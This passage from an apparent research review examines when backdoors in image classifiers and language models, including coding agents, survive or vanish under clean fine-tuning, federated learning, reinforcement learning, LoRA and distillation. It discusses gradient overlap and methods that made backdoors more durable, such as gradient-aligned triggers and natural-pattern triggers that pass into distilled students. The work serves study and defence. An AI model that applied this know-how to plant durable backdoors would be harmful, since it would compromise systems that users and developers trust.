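Plain fine-tuning can also remove a backdoor when triggered images are easy to separate from clean ones. *Towards Stable Backdoor Purification through Feature Shift Tuning* (2023) compared networks trained with different proportions of poisoned images. At 10%, triggered images formed their own cluster in the network's features, and retraining only the final layer on clean data easily removed the backdoor. At 1%, triggered images were mixed in with clean images of the target class, and the same retraining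 was not enough to remove the backdoor. Fine-tuning the whole network did not separate them either.

The conflict with the two-stage test may come partly from the word "separable". Two clusters can be far apart and still share directions, so a separable backdoor need not be orthogonal to the clean data. The sign of the overlap could also explain the 1% result. If triggered images share features with clean images of the target class, further training on those clean images reinforces the link between those features and the target label. Such overlap would preserve a backdoor through both plain clean training and repair.

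The gradient angle does not seem to reflect the same difference. For a patch trigger, Zhang and colleagues found an angle of 77.9° at 1% poisoning and 79.0° at 10%, and fine-pruning reduced ASR to about 1% in both cases. Either the feature clusters and the gradient angle measure different things, or the networks in the two papers differed in ways that neither measure captures.

### How well the angle predicts removal

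Zhang and colleagues describe a noteworthy correlation between an attack's properties and how well defences work against it. For the gradient angle, most of the correlation comes from two attacks, Reflection and Composite. Across all 13 attacks, the rank correlation between gradient overlap and remaining ASR is about 0.2 for fine-pruning, 0.3 for NAD, 0.2 for ANP and 0.8 for SEAM. Without Reflection and Composite, the correlation falls to about −0.4 for fine-pruning, 0 for NAD and −0.3 for ANP. It is still about 0.6 for SEAM, but SEAM reduced ASR to 4% or less for all 11 other attacks, so there is little variation to predict.

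Lira and SIG are the clearest exceptions. Their angles are almost the same as Blend's, at 72° to 73°. Fine-pruning and NAD nearly eliminated Blend but left Lira at 60% and 100%, and SIG at 79% and 96%. Instagram, DFST and WaNet are exceptions in the opposite direction. They have more overlap, with angles of 62° to 65°, but both methods reduced all three to below 5%.

The paper's second measure, linearity, might account for some of this. Linearity is how well a straight-line fit predicts changes in a layer's output from changes in its input, among the neurons most involved in the backdoor. Zhang and colleagues expect attacks that score low on either measure to withstand some defences. SIG's linearity is fairly low, at 0.77 out of 1. But Lira scores 1.00 and they count its angle as orthogonal, so neither measure explains its survival. Instagram, DFST and WaNet score low on both measures but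 did not survive.

The exceptions also change with the dataset. On GTSRB, fine-pruning and NAD removed Lira almost completely but left Instagram and DFST with an ASR of 65% to 78%. These results fit the angles measured on CIFAR-10 better than the CIFAR-10 results do. However, the paper does not report these attacks' angles on GTSRB, which may have been different.

#### Changing the overlap of a single trigger

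Comparing different attacks mixes overlap with everything else that distinguishes their triggers. Zhang and colleagues also changed how the network learned a given trigger, which is a better test. In one variation, the network learned the backdoor with less confidence. In another, label-specific poisoning, the trigger worked only on images from one class. Results for the patch trigger on CIFAR-10:

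| Variation | Angle | ASR after fine-pruning | ASR after NAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full confidence | 78.6° | 3.7% | 1.8% |
| Low confidence | 66.4° | 13.8% | 17.8% |
| Aeroplanes only, labelled as cars | 50.3° | 7.2% | 11.9% |
| Cats only, labelled as frogs | 49.4° | 50.1% | 43.1% |
| Horses only, labelled as trucks | 46.9° | 9.1% | 11.5% |

Every variation increased both the overlap and the ASR left after repair, as Zhang and colleagues predicted. But the size of the angle was a poor predictor of how much survived. The horse backdoor had the most overlap, but its ASR after repair was about a fifth to a quarter of the cat backdoor's. The low-confidence backdoor had considerably less overlap than the horse backdoor but survived somewhat better.

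Initial strength cannot explain the low-confidence result. The network gave the target label an average probability of 0.68 on triggered images, compared with 0.99 at full confidence. The factor π(1 − π) from the theory of fine-tuning implies that a clean update should shift the less certain backdoor about 20 times as easily, but that backdoor survived repair slightly better. With a blended trigger, the gradient angle fell from 78.6° to 62.6° and the ASR after fine-pruning rose from 0.3% to 7.4%.

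Differences of this size may be partly noise. The paper reports WaNet twice with apparently identical settings, once in its tests of poisoning rates and once in its tests of confidence. The angle was 59.8° in one and 73.8° in the other. This 14° gap is larger than the 12° drop that low confidence caused for the patch trigger. Without repeated runs, only the effect of label-specific poisoning is clearly larger than this variation. It reduced the angle to 47°–53° for all three triggers tested.

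### How long backdoors last in federated learning

Earlier evidence on forgetting comes from studies of federated learning, in which many devices train copies of a shared model on their own data and a server combines their updates. An attacker who controls a few devices can plant a backdoor and leave. The honest devices then continue training, which amounts to clean fine-tuning. Several of these studies compared backdoors that resembled the honest devices' data to different degrees, but none measured gradient angles.

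*How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (2018) reports that a model forgets a backdoor faster if its trigger resembles features in the honest devices' data. One of its backdoors made a classifier label green cars as birds, and another did the same for cars in front of vertically striped walls. The striped-wall backdoor worked better, and the paper suggests this is because green cars are closer to the honest devices' images. This explanation was a guess made after seeing the results. The paper did not measure similarity, and it tested each backdoor on only three held-out images.

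In the same paper's word-prediction experiments, backdoors with common sentences as triggers faded sooner than those with rare ones. The mechanism is easier to identify here. Word embeddings, the vectors that represent individual words, made up 94% of the model's weights, and each device updated only the embeddings of words in its own data. The embedding of a rare trigger word therefore seldom changed, as expected for an inactive feature that receives no gradient.

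*Neurotoxin* (Zhang, Panda et al., 2022) found the same pattern. With a standard attack, backdoors triggered by common words disappeared almost immediately, while those triggered by phrases that named particular places lasted longer. Shortening a trigger phrase from three words to a single common word cut the backdoor's lifespan, defined as the number of rounds before its accuracy fell below 50%, from 78 rounds to 32. The loss also curved less sharply around more durable backdoors, as the second-order term in the effect of a clean step would predict. Gradient angles cannot measure this source of durability.

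*Attack of the Tails* (Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues, 2020) varied the overlap directly. It studied "edge-case" backdoors, which affect natural but unusual inputs, such as photographs of Southwest Airlines planes that the model learns to classify as trucks. The researchers gave honest devices some of the same unusual inputs with correct labels. Across five image and text tasks, the backdoor weakened as the honest devices' share rose from 0% to 50% to 90%, though it was still fairly strong at 50%.

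That experiment shows that contradictory examples weaken a backdoor, but it does not measure forgetting under clean fine-tuning. The attacker kept taking part, so the result reflects both planting and erasing the backdoor. The honest devices also held the trigger inputs, which clean fine-tuning excludes by definition.

A follow-up, *Enhancing the Effectiveness and Durability of Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025), removed the attackers after 400 rounds of training on CIFAR-10. The attack success rate (ASR) stayed high for a backdoor designed to be distinct from the main task, while it gradually declined for BadNets and the *Neurotoxin* attack. This agrees with the overlap hypothesis, but the method also optimised the trigger, so separation from the main task may not be the only reason the backdoor lasted.

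#### Original class and target class

The most informative of these experiments separates two kinds of similar data. In *Chameleon*, Dai and Li (2023) planted a backdoor that made a classifier label cars in front of striped walls as birds. They then removed different classes of images from the honest devices' data. The backdoor lasted much longer when they removed ordinary cars and faded sooner when they removed birds. Removing other classes made little difference.

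Ordinary cars look like the triggered images but have a different label, so training on them contradicts the backdoor. Birds have the attacker's chosen label, so training on them helps maintain the backdoor. Cars probably contribute negatively to the gradient overlap, and birds positively. The evidence is a set of curves for one backdoor in one network, but it supports the sign-based explanation for the backdoors that survived when their features mixed with those of the target class.

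Dai and Li also found that a backdoor can fade sooner in a larger network. With a standard attack on striped-wall cars, ASR stayed above 40% for 215 rounds in ResNet-18 but only 13 in the deeper ResNet-34. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues measured more orthogonal gradients in larger networks, so if orthogonality protected backdoors from clean training, ResNet-34 should have kept this one longer. The two studies used different architectures and triggers, so the comparison is only suggestive.

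Zhang, Cheng and colleagues measured an angle that averages over clean images of all ten classes, combining the classes that weaken a backdoor with the class that sustains it. Two backdoors could have the same angle of 72° even if one conflicts strongly with its original class and is strongly supported by its target class, while the other barely overlaps with either. Fine-tuning on data with few images of the target class would then weaken the first backdoor much more than the second. Measuring the angle separately for the target class and for the original classes would distinguish the two backdoors, using only the same gradients sorted by label.

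## Gradient overlap and backdoor survival in language models

The strongest claim of the overlap hypothesis is that overlap measured before clean fine-tuning predicts the attack success rate afterward. Zhan and colleagues came closest to testing this in language models. Gradient overlap and the initial strength of the backdoor both helped predict which backdoors survived in their coding agents, but their experiments only partly separate the two factors.

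### Strength and compatibility

Zhan and colleagues give each backdoored model two scores. The first is strength,

S = −log(L_bd + ε),

where L_bd is the backdoor loss and ε is a tiny constant that keeps the logarithm finite. The loss is the average of −log p over triggered inputs, where p is the probability of the whole malicious response. The other score is compatibility,

C = (G_bd · G_cl) / ‖G_bd‖,

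which is the component of the clean gradient along the backdoor gradient. It has the same sign as gradient overlap, so a negative C predicts that the first clean steps will weaken the backdoor.

Strength can distinguish backdoors that all have an ASR of 100%. When p is close to 1, −log p is almost equal to 1 − p, so S is roughly the log-odds of the malicious response. The 7-billion-parameter (7B) model had an S of 10.9, which corresponds to a probability of about 99.998%. Its log-odds would have to fall by about 11 before the response became less likely than not. For a backdoor with an S of 14.3, the log-odds would have to fall about 30% further.

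Compatibility affects how fast the log-odds fall. Differentiating S shows that one small clean step changes S by about ηC‖G_bd‖/L_bd. If the ratio ‖G_bd‖/L_bd is similar for two versions of the same model, C is a fair guide to their relative speed. Both this ratio and the length of the clean gradient, which C includes, could differ a lot between models of different sizes.

The table gives both scores and the ASR after 3,000 updates of clean fine-tuning. The altered models are versions that Zhan and colleagues changed beforehand to raise both scores.

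| Model | Strength S | Compatibility C | ASR after clean fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 9.5 | −0.121 | 8% |
| 7B | 10.9 | −0.079 | 20% |
| 30B | 10.0 | −0.135 | 7% |
| 3B, altered | 11.5 | +0.001 | 21% |
| 7B, altered | 14.3 | +0.016 | 74% |
| 30B, altered | 16.1 | +0.024 | 37% |

Compatibility was negative in all three original models, and all three lost most of their attack success rate (ASR). At each size, the altered model had higher scores and kept more of its backdoor. But the altered 30B model had the highest strength and compatibility of any model and kept half as much ASR as the altered 7B model. The positive scores also imply that the first clean step would strengthen the backdoors in the altered models, yet two of the three ended with an ASR below 40%.

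Differences in scale between the models might explain the 30B result. It might also be because Zhan and colleagues measured strength on the examples used to train the backdoor, but measured ASR on new tasks. A large model can memorise its training examples and score very highly on them without learning a backdoor that carries over equally well to new tasks. Zhan and colleagues also computed compatibility from a separate set of clean examples, not from the fine-tuning data.

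Across these six models, the rank correlation with final ASR is about 0.94 for compatibility and 0.89 for strength. The two scores also have a rank correlation of 0.94 with each other, so it is impossible to tell from these models which score matters more.

### Varying one score at a time

To separate the effects of strength and compatibility, Zhan and colleagues created many variants of one backdoored model and compared those that differed mainly in one of the two scores. Among variants with compatibility close to zero (between −0.009 and 0.008), the weakest backdoors kept an ASR of 23% and the strongest up to 95%. Within each of two narrow bands of strength (12.8 to 13.0 and 14.5 to 14.8), ASR generally rose with compatibility, though not at every step.

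This is the best evidence so far that gradient overlap predicts forgetting in a language model. The researchers fine-tuned each variant at least twice and measured compatibility on the same clean data they used for fine-tuning. However, the changes that distinguished the variants could also have altered other properties. The sweeps also used an earlier data split, in which some conversations used to create the variants reappeared in the clean fine-tuning set.

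Survival was very different under that earlier division, even for the original backdoors. The 7B model kept an ASR of 40% and the 3B model 49%, compared with 20% and 8% in the main experiment, although the trigger, the malicious command and the training settings were the same. The order of the two models also reversed, so the order of the original models in the table may be partly due to chance.

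Four altered versions of the 7B model from the main experiment show what the two scores do not measure. The false-trigger rate is the share of clean inputs that trigger the backdoor behaviour.

| Altered 7B model | S | C | False-trigger rate before fine-tuning | ASR after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong and selective | 14.3 | +0.016 | 5% | 74% |
| Weak and selective | 5.5 | +0.006 | 0% | 5% |
| Moderately strong, unselective | 9.3 | −0.058 | 99% | 0% |
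| Stronger, unselective | 11.7 | −0.508 | 87% | 0% |

The weak backdoor survived less well than the original 7B backdoor, which kept 20% despite a compatibility of −0.079, so a favourable gradient evidently did not make up for low initial strength. The moderately strong, unselective backdoor had slightly better compatibility than the original and was only somewhat weaker, but clean training eliminated it within the first pass through the data.

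The false-trigger rate probably explains much of that difference. A model that runs the malicious command on 99% of clean inputs has tied the behaviour to features that clean inputs share, so almost every clean example contradicts it. A selective backdoor depends more on features that only the trigger activates. Two backdoors with similar initial gradients may therefore respond very differently to prolonged clean training.

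### New data and larger steps

The theory predicts that clean training changes little once the model fits the clean data, regardless of overlap. Zhan and colleagues continued fine-tuning the original 7B model, which had already trained on the same 5,000 examples almost five times. Another 3,100 updates on these examples lowered ASR only from 20% to 17%. They then split the run in two. ASR was 16% after 800 more updates on the old examples, but 2% after 3,100 updates on examples new to the model.

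The trigger was absent from both the old and new examples, so support overlap cannot account for the difference. Remaining error on the new data is a plausible explanation. The comparison is confounded, though, because the run on new data was longer and used examples from failed attempts at the tasks, while the original examples came from successful ones.

The learning rate can also determine whether a backdoor survives. *Thinking Wrong in Silence* (2026) studied models that reason in internal vectors instead of words. After 25 epochs of clean fine-tuning at a learning rate of 0.00003 or below, ASR was at least 99% under every weight decay setting. At 0.0001, it was 33% without weight decay, 69% with a decay of 0.01 and 0% with 0.1. Each figure comes from 100 test inputs, and the lack of a steady trend across weight decay settings suggests that results vary considerably between runs. Still,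 the initial gradient overlap does not depend on the learning rate, so it could not have predicted these outcomes by itself.

### Reinforcement learning after fine-tuning

Zhan and colleagues next trained the fine-tuned agents with reinforcement learning that rewarded them for resolving software issues. This hardly changed ASR. In the original models, it fell from 8% to 7% at 3B, stayed at 20% at 7B and rose from 7% to 8% at 30B. In the altered models, it changed by at most two percentage points.

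Some changes were larger when the trigger appeared at the earliest possible point in the conversation. ASR rose from 6% to 12% in the original 30B model and from 34% to 42% in the altered 7B model. With 100 test prompts, either rise could be noise. In the original 7B model from the earlier data split, ASR rose from 51% to 70%, which is less likely to be noise.

In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) argue that training an agent with rewards for completing tasks is unlikely to remove a backdoor and may even reinforce it, because a backdoored agent still completes its tasks. Zhan and colleagues report that such training improved task success in that study but left ASR essentially unchanged. Hu and colleagues found that reinforcement learning sometimes lowered ASR, but only modestly.

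A simpler explanation is that reinforcement learning barely changed the weights. In Zhan and colleagues' experiment, it lasted 150 steps at a peak learning rate of 0.0000005, compared with 3,000 steps at 0.00005 for supervised fine-tuning. Adam moves a weight by roughly the learning rate at each step, so reinforcement learning could move a weight only about one two-thousandth as far. Small changes matter most when the backdoor response is about as likely as not, which may be why the largest rise started from an ASR near 50%. To test whether reinforcement learning itself weakens backdoors less, an experiment would have to compare the two methods after similar changes to the weights.

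### Two cosines from a smaller model

*Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* compared two triggers in a Qwen model with half a billion parameters. Both made the model refuse to classify the sentiment of film reviews. Cui and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on clean reviews. For a trigger made of rare tokens, the cosine between the backdoor and clean gradients was 0.20, and the attack success rate fell from 100% to 70%. For a trigger chosen to align the gradients, the cosine was 0.60 and the attack success rate stayed at 100%.

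The result is consistent with the hypothesis that aligned gradients preserve a backdoor, but it consists of only two data points. The triggers also differed in ways other than their gradients. Both backdoors began with an ASR of 100%, but one could still have been much stronger than the other.

Cui and colleagues describe the rare-token trigger as conflicting with the clean task. Yet a cosine of 0.20 is positive, so under the first-order theory, clean training should have slightly strengthened the backdoor. The mismatch could arise because the sign changed during training, or because they took the gradients with respect to the token embeddings that the final layer produces, not the weights. Such a gradient leaves out activation overlap and reflects only the error signals at one depth in the network.

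The similarity between clean and poisoned gradients can vary considerably with layer depth. In *A Gradient Control Method for Backdoor Attacks on Parameter-Efficient Tuning*, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2023) measured the cosine between these gradients at each layer while training small modules added to BERT, an older language model, on clean and poisoned reviews together. The gradients became less similar towards the output when the modules were placed after each layer, but similarity was higher and varied less when they were placed alongside the layers. The researchers suspected that conflicting gradients contribute to backdoor forgetting, but they took these measurements during poisoning and didn't test whether the cosine predicts ASR.

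Other results from Cui and colleagues suggest that alignment matters beyond the two measured cosines. In a 1.5-billion-parameter model, they compared the aligned trigger with one chosen only to elicit the refusal reliably. Both backdoors started at 100%. After fine-tuning on the same clean reviews, the aligned backdoor stayed at 100% and the other fell to 4%.

They also fine-tuned the model with the aligned backdoor on programming and mathematics. ASR was 67% when the training data contained no film reviews and 100% when clean reviews were mixed in. The reviews also raised accuracy on the original sentiment task from 81% to 88%. Positive gradient overlap would predict this pattern, since training that maintains the clean task would also maintain the backdoor. But replaying old data could also have limited how much the model changed overall.

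The effect was smaller in Zhan and colleagues' 7B coding agent. After clean fine-tuning, an aligned trigger still had an attack success rate of 52%, compared with 40% for the ordinary trigger.

### Removing one backdoor and losing another

Training on clean text sometimes has no effect on a backdoor, even when training on a few examples containing a *different* trigger removes it. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues, 2026) studied six models from three families, each with up to eight backdoors. Each trigger was a string of three unusual words. Two triggers switched the model's output to French or German, two made it positive or negative, two changed it to capitals or lower case, and two made the model output a fixed sentence such as "MY NAME IS BOB".

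In the control runs, the models trained for 20 steps on ordinary web text, about 84 million tokens, and kept their backdoors. In the other runs, 1% of the documents, only about 200 per run, contained one of the triggers followed by normal text, which taught the model to ignore that trigger. This removed the targeted backdoor and often suppressed others whose triggers never appeared in the data.

The control is weaker evidence that backdoors persist than its number of tokens suggests. It lasted only twenty updates, and its text came from the same collection as most of the data used to plant the backdoors, so the model had little left to learn from that text. The control does show that ordinary forgetting cannot explain why the other runs suppressed backdoors they did not target.

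Removing one backdoor suppressed only some of the others. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, training the model to ignore the German trigger also disabled the French backdoor, as did training it to ignore either letter-case trigger. Training it to ignore the "BOB" trigger left the French backdoor almost unchanged. The fixed-sentence backdoors resisted the removal of every other type, although removing a fixed-sentence backdoor weakened some of the others.

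#### Comparing the changes inside the model

To explain these patterns, Bouger and colleagues introduced the Cross Activation Shift Distance (CASD). Suppose the question is whether removing the German backdoor will also remove the French one. The calculation has three steps:

1. Give inputs containing the French trigger to the model before and after French removal. For each attention head and each MLP block (the other main component of a transformer layer), record the average cosine distance between the two sets of activations.
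2. Do the same for German removal, still using the French trigger.
3. Add up the absolute differences between the two lists of distances.

If d_fr(k) and d_de(k) are the average shifts in component k, then

CASD = Σₖ |d_de(k) − d_fr(k)|.

As a made-up example with three components, suppose removing French produces shifts of (0.4, 0.1, 0) and removing German produces shifts of (0.3, 0.1, 0.1). The CASD between them is 0.2. If removing the "BOB" backdoor produces shifts of (0, 0, 0.1), its CASD from French removal is 0.6, so it resembles French removal much less than German removal does.

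Low CASD was associated with successful suppression. Pooled across all backdoors and training steps, the rank correlation between CASD and remaining ASR was between 0.88 and 0.96 in the four Llama and Qwen models and about 0.7 in the two Gaperon models, whose language backdoors were inserted during pretraining. ASR typically stayed high until CASD fell below a threshold, then dropped sharply.

Pooling the data makes the relationship look more uniform than it is. Within the smallest Llama model, the correlations for individual backdoors average about 0.66, compared with 0.88 for the pooled data. The correlation is close to zero for one backdoor, which the model had learned only weakly. Many of the points also come from successive steps of the same run, during which CASD and ASR can fall together.

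CASD also cannot forecast forgetting, because calculating it requires the results of both removal runs. Part of the correlation is almost built in, because once a model stops switching to French, its activations on the French trigger are likely to resemble those of a model trained directly not to switch. CASD also compares only the sizes of the shifts, so two removals could change a component in opposite directions and still look identical.

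#### Shared behaviour and shared triggers

All the triggers had the same format, so the models could have learned to ignore any odd string of three words, as Bouger and colleagues acknowledge. That cannot be the whole explanation, because the "BOB" trigger had the same format and its backdoor usually survived. Similarity between the backdoors' behaviours fits the pattern better. Switching to German and switching to French plausibly depend on some of the same components. The letter-case backdoors are a less obvious match, but like the language switches, and unlike a fixed sentence, they change the form of a text while continuing its subject.

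To test a different trigger format, the researchers replaced the trigger for positive text with ten owl emojis. Training the model to ignore the emojis still noticeably weakened the French backdoor, although removing the French backdoor had little effect on the emoji one. This is weak evidence that transfer can occur between triggers that look nothing alike, because the test covered only one pair of backdoors.

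*Backdoor Collapse* (2025) gives another reason to think that outputs matter. When new backdoors that shared a response overwrote the responses of older ones, the old and new triggers came to cluster together in the model's internal representations. But trigger similarity must also matter, since Huang, Puri and colleagues found that a second backdoor damaged the first most when their triggers were of the same type.

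For the overlap hypothesis, this means that data can erode a backdoor through the components that produce its behaviour, even if the data never activates its trigger features. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025) reports that 100 examples of German questions answered in English were enough to bring the attack success rate below 30% in GPT-3.5-turbo. The choice of examples suggests that the backdoor affected the language of the answer. If so, the training data addressed that behaviour directly, unlike general web text.

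### Why low-rank fine-tuning fails to forget

Many people fine-tune language models with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weight matrix W and learns a small correction, sΔW, where s is a fixed scale and ΔW is the product of two thin matrices. The thin matrices limit the correction's rank (the number of independent directions it can use). Backdoors tend to survive LoRA better than they survive full fine-tuning, which can change every weight.

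*Why LoRA Fails to Forget* (Luong and Chen, 2026) compares the two methods using earlier results from Zhao and colleagues. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) of a backdoor triggered by the string "mn" after fine-tuning on three clean datasets. Before fine-tuning, ASR was above 95%.

| Model | Film reviews: full / LoRA | Product reviews: full / LoRA | Grammar judgements: full / LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
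| BERT | 78% / 100% | 43% / 93% | 100% / 100% |
| RoBERTa | 14% / 100% | 46% / 100% | 100% / 100% |
| LLaMA | 34% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% |

The poisoned training had used sentiment data in every case. Full fine-tuning usually weakened the backdoor when the clean task was also sentiment, and had almost no effect when the task was judging grammar. This difference may not support the prediction that a similar task erodes a backdoor more, because a model with no backdoor might also often choose the attacker's target label on the grammar task. The target was label 0, which means "unacceptable" in the standard version of the grammar dataset, and inserting "mn" makes a sentence ungrammatical.

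#### A threshold for the size of the update

A common explanation for LoRA's weakness is that a low-rank correction has too few directions to overwrite a backdoor. Luong and Chen argue that the correction is mainly too small, and that its direction is also unfavourable. For a linear classifier, they prove that fine-tuning suppresses the backdoor on a triggered input if

s > (ρ_bd/ρ_eff) × (σ_W/σ_Δ).

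Here σ_W and σ_Δ are the largest singular values of the original weights and the correction, which measure the most each can stretch an input. ρ_bd measures how strongly the original weights favour the backdoor label over the correct one. ρ_eff equals ρ_cl − ρ_tr, where ρ_cl measures how strongly the correction favours the correct label on the clean input and ρ_tr is an upper bound on how much adding the trigger can change that effect. The result requires ρ_eff to be positive.

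If σ_W is 10, σ_Δ is 0.5, ρ_bd is 0.5 and ρ_eff is 0.25, the threshold is 2 × 20 = 40. Luong and Chen used a scale of 1 or 2 in their LoRA runs. Exceeding the threshold is sufficient but not necessary for suppression, so a smaller correction might also work.

In their BERT and RoBERTa models, the corrections did have much smaller singular values than the original weights. An experiment on LLaMA supports the emphasis on size. Luong and Chen multiplied a finished LoRA correction by larger and larger factors. ASR stayed near its maximum at first and then dropped sharply. The scaling changed neither the correction's rank nor its direction, so low rank alone had not prevented forgetting. At a scale of 128, however, accuracy on clean inputs also fell.

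As in the linear example from the theory, such a correction could bring ASR to zero by raising the correct label's score on all similar inputs, without erasing the link from trigger to response. Overlap would still affect the outcome through ρ_cl and ρ_tr, but we cannot tell from a measure of direction alone whether the update is large enough.

### Clean data that strengthens a backdoor

Clean data can also help create a backdoor if the model sees it *during* the poisoned training. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on 5,000 lists of numbers. Another copy of the model had written the lists under an instruction to answer in German, and every request came from a user named Michael. The lists contained no German. After this training, the model never answered Michael in German. When the researchers added 100,000 ordinary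 lists requested by other users to the training data, the model answered Michael in German 72% of the time and still never answered anyone else in German.

Longer training does not explain the effect, because the same number of steps on the 5,000 lists alone produced no German. The effect also occurred in an image classifier, without a second model. The researchers put a white patch on 500 images of digits from 0 to 4 and labelled them 7. The classifier then classified 9.8% of patched 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s as 7s. After they added 9,000 unpatched images of digits from 0 to 4 with correct labels, this rose to 60.5%. Adding the same number of correctly labelled 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s instead lowered it to 6.2%.

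A regression model shows how this can happen. Let t be the weight that the model gives to the task, such as continuing a list of numbers, and g the weight it gives to the trigger. There are n_p poisoned examples, which contain both features and should produce an output of 1, and n_c clean ones, which contain only the task and should produce 0. Training minimises

n_p(1 − t − g)² + (a + q·n_c)t² + c·g²,

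where q measures how closely the clean task matches the poisoned one, and a and c are penalties for changing each weight. Clarke and colleagues assume that a is much smaller than c, because the task is a much larger part of the input than a name. Setting the derivatives to zero gives the trigger's weight:

g = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c)).

With their illustrative values of a = 50 and c = 1,500, and closely matched clean data (q = 1), the formula gives these weights:

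| Training data | Task weight t | Trigger weight g | Output with task and trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 poisoned | 0.96 | 0.03 | 0.99 |
| 5,000 poisoned and 100,000 clean | 0.01 | 0.76 | 0.77 |

A model trained on poisoned data alone can fit it most easily by attaching the behaviour to the task. The clean examples rule that out, so the model has to attach the behaviour to the trigger. Evaluation prompts contain the name but not the number task, so only g affects the answer.

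The same model may explain why the order of training matters. Suppose we train on clean examples of the task only after the poisoned training has finished. This pushes t towards zero but leaves g unchanged, because the examples don't contain the trigger. The output with both features would fall from 0.99 to 0.03 for the model in the first row, but only from 0.77 to 0.76 for the one in the second. The backdoor that looked stronger on its own training data would therefore be the one that disappears. The unselective backdoors of Zhan and colleagues behaved like the first case, losing all their ASR within one pass through the clean data.

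This last step goes beyond what Clarke and colleagues tested, since they mixed the two kinds of data in a single run. Their regression also omits the optimiser, even though the model never learned to answer Michael in German when trained with LoRA and plain gradient descent instead of Adam. The regression doesn't explain why a smaller Gemma model learned the backdoor from 50,000 or more poisoned examples with no clean data.

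The clean data had its full effect only when it resembled the poisoned data. In another experiment, the poisoned examples showed a model gaming its evaluation criteria under a prompt that asked it to. A model trained only on these examples gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 6.7% of the time under that prompt. Mixing in ordinary answers to the same kinds of task raised the rate to 15.7%. Mixing in general instructions from a common dataset raised it only to 9.7%, and with school mathematics problems, it was 6.0%.

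## Distillation, where overlap carries a backdoor into a new model

Fine-tuning starts from a model that already contains the backdoor, so the backdoor survives if training doesn't affect it. In distillation, a new model (the student) learns to imitate the outputs of an existing one (the teacher), often to make a smaller model that keeps most of the teacher's abilities. The student starts without the backdoor and can only learn it from the teacher's outputs. If trigger inputs and clean data have disjoint features, the backdoor should therefore survive fine-tuning but not spread through distillation.

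### Starting weights and labels

Wang and Zhao (2025), in *BackWeak*, give the standard loss for training a student classifier, which is roughly

loss = (1 − α) × (error against the true label) + ατ² × (difference from the teacher's probabilities).

The weight α sets how much the student relies on the teacher. The temperature τ flattens both models' probabilities before the comparison, so small probabilities count for more. Developers of language models often train the student on text the teacher generates instead of on its probabilities.

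The linear model from the theory of clean updates shows what to expect. Suppose a model with starting weights w₀ trains on clean inputs, and the labels come from some rule w_L · x. Gradient descent that fits these labels exactly replaces the part of w₀ that lies in the span of the clean inputs and leaves the rest alone. If t_in and t_out are the parts of the trigger inside and outside that span, the trigger's effect on the score after training is

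w_L · t_in + w₀ · t_out.

The labels determine the effect of the part that clean data cover, and the starting weights determine the rest. If the truthful rule gives the trigger no effect, there are four cases:

| Starting weights | Source of labels | Trigger outside the clean span | Trigger inside the clean span |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored | Truth | Backdoor survives | Backdoor disappears |
| Backdoored | Backdoored teacher | Backdoor survives | Backdoor survives |
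| New | Backdoored teacher | No backdoor | Student acquires backdoor |
| New | Truth | No backdoor | No backdoor |

The first row is clean fine-tuning and the third is distillation. In the second, an exact copy of the teacher would learn nothing from distillation, because its outputs already match the teacher's. Pang, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Cleansing with Unlabeled Data*, avoided this problem by resetting some of the copy's weights at random before distilling on clean images. This cut the ASR of BadNets, the patch attack, from 99.9% to 3.0%. Against another attack, their method left an ASR of 1.8%, compared with 97% after ordinary fine-tuning on labelled images.

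### Artificial triggers and natural patterns

In *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) compared triggers with low and high support overlap on ImageNet, a set of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. The four low-overlap attacks used artificial triggers, such as a patch or a slight warping of the image. The two high-overlap attacks used patterns that some unaltered photographs already contain. One used the appearance of a small region, and the other used the image's low-frequency content (its broad variations in brightness and colour). About 5% of training images matched the first pattern and 3% the second, and the teacher learned to assign these images to the attacker's class.

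After distillation on unaltered images with α = 0.7, the ASR of the artificial triggers fell from between 96% and 100% in the teachers to below 1% in every student. The ASR of the natural patterns fell only from at least 99.9% to between 94.8% and 99.0%. The students' architecture mattered little, since the backdoors also passed from a convolutional teacher to a small Vision Transformer, with ASRs of 88% and 96%.

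The distillation images were clean in that nobody had altered them, but some contained the trigger pattern. This overlap carries the backdoor to the student, and it also reduced the teacher's accuracy because the teacher misclassified those images. A ResNet-50 teacher was 76.7% accurate without a backdoor, 73.1% with the small-region backdoor and 74.6% with the low-frequency one.

Lee and colleagues then changed the distillation images while keeping the teacher fixed. The students' ASRs were 94.7% and nearly 100% with a 50-class subset of ImageNet that included the attacker's target class, but exactly 0% without that class. Lee and colleagues conclude that a backdoor transfers only if the student's data support the pattern.

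The small-region pattern was spread fairly evenly across classes, so many images with it should have remained after one class was removed, and the teacher should still have assigned them to the target class. A simpler explanation for an ASR of exactly 0% is that the student may no longer have had that class among its possible answers. A better test would remove every image with the pattern and keep the target class.

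Their measurements inside the networks are more informative. For each backdoor, they identified the four channels (groups of neurons that respond to the same pattern across an image) that contributed most to the attacker's class on triggered images. They ranked these channels against ordinary ones by their contribution on 20,000 random clean images. The channels for artificial triggers ranked between the 1st and 21st percentiles, and those for natural patterns between the 28th and 79th. With the top eight channels, the ranges were 1st to 22nd for artificial triggers and 42nd to 57th for natural patterns.

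This roughly measures the extent to which clean data contain what the trigger adds. It separates the backdoors that transferred from those that did not, though the gap is small with four channels. It did not predict how much a backdoor transferred, since the backdoors with artificial triggers at the 1st and 21st percentiles were equally absent from the students.

A backdoor whose trigger is rare in natural images can still transfer to a student through unusual images. *Revisiting Data-Free Knowledge Distillation with Poisoned Teachers* (Hong, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) tested ten triggers on CIFAR-10. None transferred when the student learned from 10,000 clean images like those in the teacher's training set. With three methods that don't use such images, between three and eight of the ten triggers had an ASR above 90% in the student.

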